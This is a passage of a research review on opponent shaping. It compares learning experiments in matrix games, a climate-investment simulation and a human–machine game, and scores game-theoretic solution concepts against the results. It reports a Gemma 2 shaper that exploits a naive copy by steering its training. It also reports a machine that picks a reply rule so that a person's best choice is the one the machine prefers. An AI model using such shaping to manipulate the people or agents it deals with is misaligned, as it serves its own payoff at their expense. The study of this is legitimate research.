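*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested shaping with a small language model, Gemma 2, in 20-round games. Two copies of the model played each other, each answering with a single word-like token. A naive copy updated its parameters after every game. The shaper updated only after five games and saw a running count of all outcomes, so it could learn how its play affected the other copy's training. The results below are per-round averages over five seeds, except for the naive pairs in Chicken and Stag Hunt, which had ten.

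| Game | Payoffs | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | CC 3, 3; DD 1, 1; lone defector 4, lone cooperator 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | Both swerve 2, 2; one goes straight 3, 1; crash −5, −5 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag 4, 4; both hunt hare 1, 1; lone hare hunter 3, lone stag hunter 0 | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

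In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner ended up cooperating almost all the time while the shaper defected. The learner could have earned about 1 more per round by always defecting against the same actions, so its regret was large. The shaper earned more than any extortion policy could, because extortion has to leave a well-adapted opponent better off than under mutual defection, and this learner was not well adapted. Training lasted only 200 to 300 epochs, and it is unclear whether the learner would eventually have started to defect.

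These experiments paired one shaper with one naive learner, so they do not show what two shapers would do. The results in Chicken do show that starting policies can decide which of two Nash equilibria the players reach. When one naive learner could also see the outcomes of earlier rounds in the same game, it reached its preferred equilibrium in 80% of runs. But when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's actions, which changed how that player initially behaved, the same learner always ended up at its worse equilibrium. A true shaper scored close to 3 against the same opponent, so shaping can override the effect of initial policies, at least when the other learner is naive.

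The naive pairs in Stag Hunt had a similar selection problem. The game has one Nash equilibrium where both players hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. Yet 90% of the naive pairs settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag.

### Mutual shaping with many agents

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied mutual shaping to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend part of their capital on reducing the risk of climate disasters, which benefits everyone. All the agents used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that changes how each agent evaluates its actions. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Agent i replaces its own advantage at time t with

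Aᵢ(t) + βγ · Pᵢ(t) · Σⱼ Aⱼ(t)

where Pᵢ(t) is the discounted sum of agent i's own past advantages, Σⱼ adds up the other agents' current advantages, and β sets the strength of shaping. If things have been going better than expected for an agent, it reinforces actions that help the others. If they have been going worse, it reinforces actions that hurt them.

Over ten seeds, the shaping agents produced more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, even when the PPO investors received extra rewards for backing climate-friendly companies. This is weaker evidence about social dilemmas than it seems. The selfish PPO agents spent more on reducing climate risk than the shaping agents did, but with poor timing and little coordination, whereas defectors would have spent too little. All the shaping companies also shared one set of parameters, so each update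 changed every company at once. The PPO companies in the main comparison had separate parameters because sharing made them do worse.

Duque and colleagues suggest that part of the success comes from an error early in training. Each agent's estimates of its future rewards lag behind its improving policy, so its actions look better than expected. Pᵢ is therefore positive on average, and the agent gives positive weight to the others' payoffs. This bias disappears as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may have avoided the worse equilibria. If so, the temporary bias helps determine which outcome the agents reach, but it does not make that outcome stable.

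### People and machines

Chasnov and colleagues provide the clearest test of several numerical predictions in one game. A person chooses an action h and a machine chooses m, and each has a cost to minimise. The machine's cost is m²/2 + h² − hm. The researchers chose the person's cost so that different solution concepts would predict different actions:

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
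|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's preferred outcome | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Play shifted from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine sped up, but the two extremes are special cases. At the slowest of the seven speeds, zero, the machine held its Nash action of −0.2. At the fastest, it copied the person's action at every step. These two cases test whether people find the best reply to a fixed action and to a copying rule, not whether two adapting learners would reach a Nash equilibrium.

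In a simulation by Isa (2024), a computer player replaced the person and estimated its slope by trying several actions. Play again moved towards Nash with slow machines and towards Stackelberg with fast ones. If the machine is fast enough, a player who experiments this way also captures the effect of the machine's replies, which would explain why speed matters.

The machine gained most when it adjusted its reply rule. If it commits to playing 5/11 of whatever the person plays, the linear terms in h cancel out of the person's cost, leaving only h² and a constant, so the person's best action is 0. The machine then also plays 0, which gives it the lowest possible cost. In the experiment, the machine searched for a good rule by trial and error over ten adjustments. Its final cost was not significantly different from the minimum, although its rule differed significantly from the predicted 5/11.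 With 20 people per experiment, a non-significant difference is only modest evidence that a prediction was exactly right.

Chasnov and colleagues point out that people could protect themselves by reasoning about how the machine chooses its rule, but the machine could then do the same one level higher. They did not see this regress in practice. The person adapted to the machine's rule without trying to influence it, so only the machine was shaping.

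### Scoring the concepts

The prisoner's dilemma experiments produced three main patterns: naive learners defected against each other, agents trained to shape each other cooperated, and a shaper could push a naive learner's payoff below what the learner could guarantee itself. The table shows what each concept implies about these patterns. For learning equilibrium, the table considers only the rules in Lu and colleagues' tournament.

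| Concept | Naive pairs reach DD | Shaping pairs reach CC | Naive learner falls below its guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the stage game | Predicted | Excluded | Excluded |
| Nash equilibrium with an open horizon | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Metarational and sequential stability | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| Largest consistent set, two actions and joint moves | Excluded | Predicted | Excluded |
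| Learning equilibrium | Excluded | Predicted | Excluded |
| No-regret learning | Predicted | Excluded | Excluded |
| Subjective embedded equilibrium, known payoffs | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |

An "excluded" entry does not always refute the concept. Learning equilibrium excludes naive pairs because either designer would gain by switching to M-FOS, but the researchers had assigned the naive rules, so nobody could switch. The no-regret results likewise apply only to learners with low regret, and the exploited language model's regret was not low. The largest consistent set does predict incorrectly for naive learners, because they adjust separately and cannot move jointly from DD to CC.

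Three of the concepts allow both CC and DD, so neither of Weis and colleagues' results refutes them. But these concepts can't explain why the results differ. The outcome changed with the mix of opponents and with what agents knew about them, while the payoffs, the number of rounds and the learning algorithm stayed the same. A concept that uses only the payoffs of the two-player game must allow the same outcomes in every case.

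Rest points and attractors can account for a change of opponents, because it also changes the learning process. LOLA's crash in Chicken is an outcome of this kind. But nobody has worked out the attractors for the neural networks in the other experiments independently of the training runs, so these concepts have not yet yielded a falsifiable prediction.

### What selects between cooperation and defection

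The mix of opponents has the strongest support, because both Weis and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used it to reach cooperation. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS learners at first faced only naive learners, which were gradually replaced by other M-FOS learners until none were left. The M-FOS learners still cooperated at the end, with policies close to tit-for-tat. Varied opponents may therefore be needed only to lead learners away from mutual defection. In Weis and colleagues' main experiment, the fixed strategies stayed throughout training. Some A2C extorters went back to defecting after training without them, but their training settings also differed, so it isn't clear whether the missing strategies were responsible.

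Information also matters, but its effect depends on how agents use it. Agents that were told their opponents' identities no longer needed to adapt, which led to defection. A record across several games let a shaper influence its opponent's learning, but a record of the current game made no difference for a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence on initial policies, which comes mainly from Chicken, shows that committing first can matter as much as learning well. When M-FOS started from a random policy, it got −0.94 against LOLA, because after its first update LOLA always drove straight. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5.

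The speed of learning clearly determined the outcome in the human–machine game, but experiments have not isolated it as a cause of cooperation. The language-model shaper learned more slowly than its opponent, but it also had a longer memory and a different objective.

### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Of these researchers, only Chasnov and colleagues calculated numerical outcomes from several solution concepts, then checked where play ended up. Weis and colleagues had a hypothesis about the direction of the result, based on the earlier work on extortion, and tested each step of it. But their equilibrium theory did not predict cooperation, since a predictive equilibrium can also be mutual defection. They also searched for good training settings in each A2C experiment and reported the best-performing ones.

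Lu and colleagues chose their schedule of opponents to reach a better equilibrium, so the resulting cooperation tests the schedule rather than a prior prediction. They explained LOLA's crashes after looking at how it had played. The language-model study varied the shaper's learning rate and other settings from game to game, mainly to keep training stable.

The climate study involved the most parameter tuning. In the original simulation, even very large rewards for climate-friendly investment barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues proved that a simplified version becomes a social dilemma when spending on climate protection is effective enough to benefit the group but not to repay the spender. They then tried different values in the full simulation and made the spending 70 times as effective as in the original.
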